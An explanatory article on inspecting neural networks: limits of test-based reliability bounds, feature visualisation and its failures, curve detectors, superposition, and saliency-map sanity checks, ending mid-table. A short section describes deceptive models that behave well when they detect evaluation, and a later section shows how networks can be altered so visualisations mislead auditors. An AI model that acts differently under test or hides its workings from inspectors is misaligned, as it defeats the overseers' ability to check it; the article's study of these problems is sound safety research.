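# Inspecting a learned model's internal function: from feature visualisation to alignment checks

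## What does it mean to check the function inside a model?

A neural network is a program that computes its outputs using a very large set of numbers, chosen by an automatic training process rather than a programmer. Such networks label photographs, steer cars and write chatbot replies. Developers who train one have an *intended function* in mind, a mapping to outputs from every input the model may meet. The *learned function* is the mapping that the trained model actually computes, and nobody writes it down. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

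Two families of methods compare the function a model has learned with the intended one. *Black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs, such as a question and the model's answer. *White-box* methods also use the numbers inside the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of white-box methods, Bereska and Gavves (2024) grant that black-box methods are practical, especially for proprietary models, but object that they don't show how a model reaches its decisions. An *inspection tool* is a white-box method for finding out what a model computes. An *alignment check* examines whether a model will do what its developers intend, and in particular whether it will cause unintended harm.

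### Weights, activations and the rest

The numbers that training chooses are the *weights*. The numbers that the network produces on the way from a particular input to its output are the *activations*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. The arithmetic runs in *layers*, each of which takes the activations of the layer before it and computes new ones. A single unit in a layer, often called a neuron, typically computes something like

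a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are activations from the previous layer, the w's and b are weights, and the max turns negative sums into zero. One such line is easy to follow. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can read its function off them the way a programmer reads code.

The *gradient* is a list that gives, for each of many numbers, how much a chosen result would change if that number increased slightly. To train a model, the computer calculates the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The same calculation can be used to inspect a model, for instance to find which pixels of an image would raise a particular activation if changed.

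Language models work on text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The usual design, the transformer, keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer, from first to last, takes the list as input and adds its result to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final list. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*.

### How a model can pass every test and still be wrong

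Suppose a toy classifier is meant to tell boats from cars. Its last step receives two activations, h, which is 1 if the picture shows a hull, and w, which is 1 if it shows water. The intended function is to answer "boat" whenever h = 1, but training has instead produced the score 0.2h + 0.8w, with the answer "boat" for any score above 0.5. In all the photographs the developers collected, the boats are afloat and the cars are on a road, so every boat scores 1, every car scores 0, and the model makes no mistakes. But a new photograph of a boat on a trailer scores 0.2, and the model calls it a car. The training error could not have exposed this problem, because the two functions give the same answers on all the collected photographs.

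The same thing happens in real classifiers, though less extremely. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Models trained on backgrounds alone still classified around 40 to 50% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Normally trained models needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

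Vision models have improved since 2020, but they still depend partly on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that matched them less and less. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds. When the object was removed, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time, out of about a thousand possible labels. Placing the object on a neutral background lowered accuracy by only about 12 to 16 points, so the models rely mainly on the object. The function they learned is mostly the intended one, but it also uses the background, and a single accuracy figure does not show how much each contributes.

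How serious this is depends on whether one measures *average-case* performance, the share of right answers over inputs from some source, or *worst-case* performance, the result on the least favourable input. Xiao and colleagues measured both. Swapping matching backgrounds for random ones lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 points in the models they trained on the nine classes, and by 6 to 14 points in models trained on the whole of ImageNet, a noticeable but perhaps tolerable loss. But when they searched for the most misleading background, they found that 87.5% of objects had at least one that made the classifier name the background's class instead. A *worst-case guarantee*, which holds for every input in a stated range, would have to exclude all such pairings, and average accuracy over random backgrounds provides very little information about them.

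Developers can also check a model against another model. In *distillation*, they train one model, the student, to imitate another model or a slower process, the teacher. The student may match the teacher's outputs on every input tested but differ on others.

### What a clean run of tests is worth

If a model fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Passing them all is unlikely when p is large, so it is evidence against a large p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is an old rule in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication and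 might conclude that it does not occur.

For a model in wide use, the bound is weak. A million tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but we cannot tell from the tests. Most test sets are also much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. A thousand queries without a failure allow up to three million failures per billion. That may be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but even one working recipe for a chemical weapon may be too many.

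Engineers in other fields also struggle to demonstrate reliability by testing alone. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability this way. The requirement in aviation is stricter still. According to Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through tests would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation's software standard instead requires a traceable record of how the developers built the program. Much of the assurance therefore comes from knowledge of the code, but no comparable record exists for a trained network.

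The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, a condition that may matter more in practice than the arithmetic. If the toy classifier passes a million tests on photographs of floating boats, we still don't know how it will classify boats on trailers. Even a small shift in the inputs can change a model's behaviour. Levy and Perl cite work in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% after minor changes of wording or format that preserved the meaning.

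Better statistics help up to a point. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely a query is to produce a bad answer, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability directly, and so find queries that go wrong only very rarely. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they can use 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the probability that the next session will show a *kind* of failure that no earlier test has shown. The bound stays valid even if a developer checks it throughout testing and stops once it is low enough. The basic version of each method assumes that test inputs come from the same source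 as real ones. Li and colleagues extend theirs to cover differences that the developer knows about, but not those that nobody has thought of.

### What an inspection can claim

A model's weights determine the whole learned function, including its outputs on inputs nobody has tried, which makes looking inside the model attractive. But an inspection tool only provides evidence for statements about parts of the model, and those statements can vary widely in strength.

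The weakest claim is about what a part *responds to*. An inspector runs many pictures through the toy classifier, notes that w is high whenever there is water, and calls it a water detector. The evidence is a correlation, and it depends on which pictures were used. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people gave the same pattern of activations very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

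An inspector can learn more by finding out what a part *causes*, which requires intervening in the model. One method, called ablation, removes the part by setting its activation to zero. Without w, the toy model's output for a floating boat drops from 1 to 0.2, and the model classifies it as a car. Without h, the output drops to 0.8, and the model still classifies it as a boat. The answer therefore depends mainly on the water and hardly on the hull, which the accuracy figures did not show. Another method replaces an activation with one from a different input. A researcher can take activations that a language model produced on "the capital of Italy is", insert them while it processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

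It is easy to find that part of a model responds to a concept and skip checking whether that part affects the output. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a concept off a model's activations. A probe can succeed even when the activations it reads have no causal effect on the output. Researchers can test for an effect by interfering with the activations, but each trial normally requires running the model again. For models with very many parts, they therefore often estimate the effects from the gradient, which is faster but only approximate.

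An inspector may also claim that *nothing else in the model matters*. Suppose the toy classifier has a third activation, s, which is 1 only if a certain sticker appears in the picture, and the score is 0.2h + 0.8w − 2s. No photograph in the collection shows the sticker, so s is always 0. The photographs therefore can't reveal what s responds to, and removing it changes nothing. An inspector who fully understood h and w could predict the classifier's answer on every available photograph and still be wrong about pictures with the sticker. The inspector can find s by reading a formula with three terms, but in a model with billions of weights, somebody has to know to look for it.

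Researchers test for completeness on a small scale. They trace the set of parts that carries out a task, called a *circuit*, then check whether any part outside it is important for that task. The check covers only the task and inputs they chose. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuits can approximate a model well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. The gap between average and worst case therefore appears in the explanation too. They add that the search for circuits tends to miss parts that suppress the behaviour under study.

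Most inspection tools measure responses and effects. This can be enough to find a flaw, and Sharkey and colleagues consider white-box evaluation likely feasible today because even a correlational reading can flag a possible problem for someone to investigate. Approving a model requires more, because whoever signs an alignment check asserts that no part of the model will produce the harmful behaviour on any input it may meet. That claim covers everything the inspector did not find. Formal proofs could in principle support it, but exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl.

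### Models that behave well under test

The toy classifier fails by accident, and a more varied set of photographs would eventually expose the failure. Alignment researchers worry more about a *deceptive model*, which behaves well when it expects a check so that it can pursue a different aim later. This expectation need not resemble human thought. It is enough that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use and that the output depends on it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

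The 3/n bound is worthless for such a model, however large n becomes. The tests correctly measure a failure rate of zero, but that rate does not carry over to deployment because the model behaves differently there. More realistic tests help only if they remove every cue the model can use to distinguish tests from deployment, and the developers do not know which cues those are. Training can make the problem worse. Sharkey and colleagues warn of methods that reward a model for faking a property to pass an evaluation.

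White-box methods have an opportunity here that black-box methods lack, because the weights are the same during and after the check. Whatever would produce the later behaviour is therefore already in the model when inspectors examine it, but it may be as inactive as the sticker detector on every input they try.

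## How does feature visualisation work, and what has it shown?

The sticker detector in the toy classifier stayed at zero because nobody had a picture of the sticker, but *feature visualisation* does not need one. A computer generates an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, and a person looks at the result and judges what the unit responds to. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the picture is adjusted.

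The obvious alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these *dataset examples*. They can't show anything the collection lacks, and they don't separate things that tend to appear together. The top photographs for w, the water detector, would nearly all show boats as well. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that it is hard to tell by eye which part of an example causes the high activation. They proposed generating the input instead, and called the method *activation maximisation*. A generated picture starts without content, so whatever appears in it is there because it raised the activation.

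### Following the gradient

In its general form, the method searches for the input x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the input becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Some limit on x is necessary, because otherwise the computer could often raise the activation forever by making the pixels more extreme. Erhan and colleagues used the simplest limit, a fixed length for x (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values).

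Suppose an image x has two pixels and is kept at length 1, and a unit has activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. At (1, 0) the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4), so a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Dividing this point by its length, 1.36, brings it back to length 1 at about (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is 4.04. Two more steps raise the activation to 4.56 and then 4.80. The maximum is 5, at (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights 3 and 4.

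For a unit in the first layer, activation maximisation only recovers the weights, which an inspector could have displayed directly. The method becomes useful deeper in the network, where the gradient depends on the input and nobody can read the best input off the weights. The activation may also have several peaks there, so the result can depend on the starting point.

Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. They began with random pixels, stepped along the gradient, rescaled, and stopped when the activation no longer rose much. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. Some of the patterns looked like parts of digits, others like corners or gratings. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, and it activated mainly the unit it was made for. But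 with patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single answer, and they doubted that a simple picture of a deep unit would exist for large images.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the score of a whole class, such as a breed of dog, minus λ times the squared length of the image, instead of fixing the length. In the two-pixel example, subtracting 2.5(x₁² + x₂²) puts the maximum at the same point, (0.6, 0.8). The pictures were recognisable, with several views of the object jumbled together.

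Simonyan and colleagues got clearer pictures by maximising a class's raw score than by maximising its probability. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "boat" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall. An image that maximises this probability may therefore look unlike a car without looking much like a boat. That may not be why the raw score worked better, since the probability may simply be harder to maximise.

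### Why the unpenalised pictures look like noise

If the computer only follows the gradient, it usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. Adding a third term to the example shows how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ now be the strengths of two patterns common in photographs, x₃ the strength of a fine checkerboard that never occurs in them, and 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃ the activation. Training never corrects the 12, because a weight on an input that is always zero doesn't affect the error. At length 1, the best input is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), with an activation of 13. The image is nearly all checkerboard, although no photograph would activate the unit that way.

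Real networks are more complicated, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) say in *Feature Visualization* that they don't fully understand where the patterns come from. They suspect layers that skip pixels or merge neighbouring ones, because these layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They also think the patterns are closely related to *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them.

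A penalty on fine detail suppresses the noise. If the computer subtracts 2.5(x₁² + x₂²) + 60x₃² in the example, the best input becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), and the checkerboard almost disappears from the picture. But the weight of 12 is still in the network, so a strong checkerboard would still activate the unit. The penalty is useful for studying how the unit behaves on photographs, but it hides the response to checkerboards from an inspector who needs to know how the unit behaves on every input.

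Much of the research after 2013 consisted of finding better penalties. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new ones to get more recognisable pictures. Blurring the image at each step removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at every step. A shift of one pixel swaps the dark and light squares of a fine checkerboard, so a pattern that raised the activation before the shift may lower it afterwards, while a large shape hardly changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the following procedure:

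1. Start from random noise.
2. Add a border of 16 pixels, shift the image by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and cut the border off.
3. Run the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image.
4. Change the image a little in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 2,560 rounds in all.

They also had the computer adjust the strengths of the waves that make up an image, from broad to fine, rather than individual pixels. This gave better pictures faster, though they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also changed which images it would eventually reach. Other researchers restricted the search to images that a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, can generate. The results look most like photographs, but it may be unclear which details come from the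 network being inspected and which from the second network.

### What the pictures showed

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied their procedure throughout GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. It is a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A "unit" in such a network is usually a *channel*, one detector copied across the whole image. Google Research's announcement of the work, *Feature Visualization* (2017), described a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects, although nobody had programmed these stages.

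However, a single picture can give the wrong idea of a unit. The image for one unit had eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The added term can also put unrelated things, such as stray eyes, into the pictures.

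### The case for curve detectors

Researchers disputed, and to some extent still dispute, whether a network's units respond to anything a person could name. Sceptics suspected that apparent object detectors really responded to textures, or to patterns people cannot see. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the question for one simple kind of unit. They claimed that certain units in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of these units in detail in *Curve Detectors*.

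Feature visualisation provided the first evidence that the units detect curves. Generating images to maximise any of the units produced curves, even with the term that rewards different images. Many of the photographs that activated one unit most showed clocks, but the generated images showed only curves, so a mere correlation with curves is unlikely. Cammarata and colleagues also recognised that a unit could behave differently at weaker activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of thing that never appears in the strongest image. Geirhos and colleagues have since built networks whose generated images are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

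So the researchers looked at the whole range of activations. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve. At high activations the images were almost all curves. But strong activations are rare, and when the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the unit's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55%. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes, because many images labelled as having no curve turned out to contain faint ones. However, they found those faint curves with a version of feature visualisation, so on this point the evidence from the images is not fully independent of the evidence from feature visualisation.

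The drawn images are more convincing. The researchers drew curves of every orientation over a range of radii, and the units responded as predicted, in some cases up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. The units responded more weakly to sharp angles, but their responses grew as the researchers rounded the angles off. When they rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the generated images had not revealed.

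The remaining arguments come from the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before, and Olah and colleagues found the positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. Later units that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output. The researchers then set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the mechanism. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units approximated the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a stronger test than judging whether a picture looks plausible, because a wrong account would probably have failed it.

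All this still doesn't rule out a rare second trigger, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they say they had understood the basics at first glance from generated images and dataset examples. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) returned to the same units with a newer tool, sparse autoencoders, which it used to break down the activations of InceptionV1's early layers. It still relied mainly on dataset examples and feature visualisation to interpret the resulting pieces.

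### Units that respond to several things

The pictures also showed that some units have no single meaning. Researchers call these *polysemantic units*. The best-known example, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, rather than a shape that cats and cars have in common.

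Olah and colleagues traced one way in which such units arise. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. The researchers named this *superposition* and suggested that it saves units. A layer of n units can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can use the combination of active units to distinguish them.

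Units with several meanings make a network's connections hard to interpret, as well as its generated images. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A unit labelled "dog detector" may also respond to cars, even if the label is right for most photographs. A generated image may show only one of the meanings, and the term that rewards different images helps only if it brings out the others. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings by describing activations in terms of combinations of units.

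### Do the pictures help people predict anything?

The researchers who made these images had spent thousands of hours with them. Two experiments using InceptionV1 and the 2017 procedure tested whether the images help other people.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants reference images for a unit and then two new photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Participants had to pick the strong one. The reference images were either generated by feature visualisation or photographs, and both sets included images for the unit's lowest activations as well as its highest. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they were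 close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they were right, almost four seconds faster than with generated images.

A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the order. The gap was wider when participants saw a full set of reference images, at 91% against 72%, and it remained when they saw only one. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that seemed especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, so the attractive examples in publications were apparently not the problem.

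Photographs have an advantage in this test because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is fair for many uses, but an alignment check also has to cover inputs unlike any in the collection, and the experiment did not test whether generated images help with those. The task was also made easy by using two photographs from the extremes of a unit's range, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to what one should expect in practice.

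Generated images might still show what causes a high activation, while photographs show what accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye rather than the whole head should be able to tell.

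The researchers recruited 50 participants online for each kind of reference image, and the two lead authors also did the task as experts.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Generated images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The simple rule of choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63% without any reference images. Results varied a good deal between units, and for most units people did little better than guessing. Covering a square is a crude intervention, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, and the square may not fit the part of the picture that matters. Still, the supposed advantage of generated images should have appeared in this test but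 did not.

These results count against treating a generated image as an explanation by itself. The image can suggest what a unit responds to, including things missing from the available photographs, but researchers then have to test the suggestion by other means. The results don't undermine the work on curve detectors, which didn't rely on people looking at nine images for a few seconds.

### Why the method carries over poorly to text

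Everything above depends on being able to make a pixel slightly brighter. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A computer can still follow the gradient through the list of numbers that represents each token in a language model. Suppose there are only two tokens, with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unit from the two-pixel example. The search ends at (0.6, 0.8) as before, but neither token has that list, so the result can't be read as text. The better of the two tokens gives an activation of 4 instead of 5. In a deep network, even the token nearest to the optimum may produce a very different activation.

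Trying every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The gradient can help choose which tokens to swap, but its predictions are reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one. The remedies for noise in images don't transfer to text either, because shifting an image by a few pixels doesn't change what it shows, while replacing one word in a sentence may reverse its meaning.

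Researchers can still use dataset examples for text, but as with BERT, what the examples suggest depends on which dataset they come from. Polysemantic units are common in language models too. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues found that units in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

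## When do visualisations mislead?

Feature visualisation finds the input that activates a unit most, which may reveal very little about how the unit behaves on other inputs. Suppose a unit takes an image x and outputs the larger of u·x and 2v·x, where u and v are perpendicular patterns of length 1 and each product measures how strongly a pattern appears in the image. Among images of length 1, the activation is highest when x = v, reaching 2, so the visualisation shows only v. But the unit also responds to u, with an activation of 1 when x = u.

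A unit that outputs just 2v·x has the same best image and maximum as this one, but its activation for u is 0. If v is water and u is the sticker from the toy classifier, an inspector who sees only the pictures would call both units water detectors and miss that the earlier unit also responds to the sticker.

In this example, running more searches would help. Wherever u·x is larger than 2v·x, the gradient is u, so a search that starts there stops at the lower peak, u. This happens for half of all random starts. A researcher would probably notice both patterns by looking at all the results instead of keeping only the strongest image. A real unit may respond to many more patterns, though, and some may be so weak that no random start leads to them.

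The image that produces the highest activation isn't always the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts brain responses, and generated images for a region that responds to faces. The cleanest face did not come from the run with the highest activation, so the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This gives more recognisable pictures, but if someone expects a face and picks the best-looking one, the result partly reflects their expectation.

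### Networks with unrelated pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's visualisations can be unrelated to how it processes photographs. They altered InceptionV1 so that visualising the units in its last layer, each of which stands for one class, produced the pictures for other classes or arbitrary images such as the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

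The altered networks also nearly always gave the same answers as the originals on 5,878 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The altered ResNet-50 did so every time, and the altered InceptionV1 did so 98.62% of the time. An auditor who ran ordinary tests would therefore have little reason to suspect that a network had been altered.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is unreliable for auditors who did not train the model. They acknowledge that an auditor who knows about a particular manipulation can easily detect it, but the developer may then find another. The experiments used networks that had been deliberately tampered with, so they show that a visualisation can be completely wrong, but not that this is common in ordinary networks.

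### Do generated images take the same route as photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that different images produce in the layers of InceptionV1, an ordinary network. If a generated image for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking a layer's units by activation gives the same order for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

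They then rescaled the result for each layer so that 1 means two images are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes. They used ten randomly chosen classes and ten generated images for each.

Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat resembled a photographed cat about as little as a photographed pizza does. The similarity rose only in the last third, and two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since these layers mostly handle edges and textures, but the low scores continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

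To test whether the low scores arose simply because generated images look strange, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from outside ImageNet, including some of objects from unfamiliar classes. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object still produced more similar activations than a generated image and an ImageNet photograph of the same class did. An ordinary change of subject matter is therefore not enough to explain the low scores.

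Geirhos and colleagues infer that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from the class units of one network. Their comparison also works position by position, with 802,816 numbers in the largest layer, so a picture that jumbles several views of a cat might score low even if the same detectors respond to it in other places. But the result undermines the assumption that an image with a high class score gets that score in the same way as a photograph. They suggest that this may be why the participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did better with photographs.

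High similarity between a visualisation's activations and those of real photographs would not prove that the visualisation is right. If a unit responds only to water, a realistic picture of a floating boat could pass this check and still mislead people about the unit. This matters for newer methods that aim for more natural pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the generated image to the statistics of real photographs, which makes it easier to recognise. That may also bring its activations closer to those of photographs, but nobody can tell by looking at the picture.

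### What a theorem rules out

Even if the search worked perfectly, anyone could infer only a limited amount from its result. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The inspector receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, and may use any rule to predict f(x) for other images x.

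An inspector who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every f, some other function gives the inspector exactly the same information, and the rule is wrong about that function by at least half the range on some input.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, x, and the inspector knows only that the activation f(x) is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0, and highest at x = 1, where it is 1. One function that fits stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. A small neural network can compute either function, so knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help.

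Geirhos and colleagues worked out which assumptions about f would help. "No" in the table means that no rule works for every function of that kind.

| What the inspector knows about f | Can the inspector predict f(x), even roughly? | Can the inspector tell whether f(x) is nearer the highest or lowest activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one that training has fitted to data as well as possible | No | No |
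| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several pixels | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

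The entry for several pixels may seem to conflict with the earlier two-pixel example, where the search recovered the weights 3 and 4, but the two cases limit the image differently. If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the functions 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 4x₁ + 3x₂ both have their maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). If the image must have length 1 instead, the maxima are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the inspector can tell the functions apart. Geirhos and colleagues mention that penalties may make such simple functions recoverable. This doesn't help much with units deep in a network, which are far from linear.

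The theorem proves that a misleading function exists but does not establish how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple, so a network could plausibly learn something like them, but they consider how often this happens an open problem. The theorem is therefore compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people can often use generated images to pick the right photograph. People may guess correctly for many of the units that networks learn, but they can't tell from the image alone which units those are.

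Showing the inspector more peaks would not solve the problem, because two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ near those points. The same argument applies to dataset examples. But the theorem does not cover an inspector who also reads the weights or measures the whole range of activations, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve detectors. Other assumptions about f might also allow better predictions.

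Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that more linear units are easier to understand, using 84 units that people had already tried to interpret. People tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). However, a different measure of linearity showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

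### A source of hypotheses

*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. Defenders of the method can reply that careful users always combined it with other evidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that it would never be enough by itself, and the case for curve detectors rested largely on drawn curves and weights. This is a fair defence of that work. But the 2017 article also claimed that generating an image separates the causes of an activation from mere correlations, which encourages people to trust the image more than they should.

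Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining generated images with dataset examples, but this protects mainly against honest mistakes. They cite Nanfack and colleagues, who changed which photographs activate a unit most without changing its generated image. An auditor who distrusts the developer therefore can't rely on one kind of picture to reveal errors in the other.

### Saliency maps and random networks

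Researchers had already found similar problems with *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered most for the network's answer. For a floating boat, a good saliency map of the toy classifier would highlight the water, and the developers would see what was wrong. The simplest map shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. It tends to look noisy, so researchers invented many variants. They often judged these by their appearance, because nobody knows the correct map for a real network.

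In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for saliency maps that doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first, and recomputed the map for the same photograph after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

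They applied the test to a large ImageNet classifier and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it produces the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how each pixel affects the class score | The map changed |
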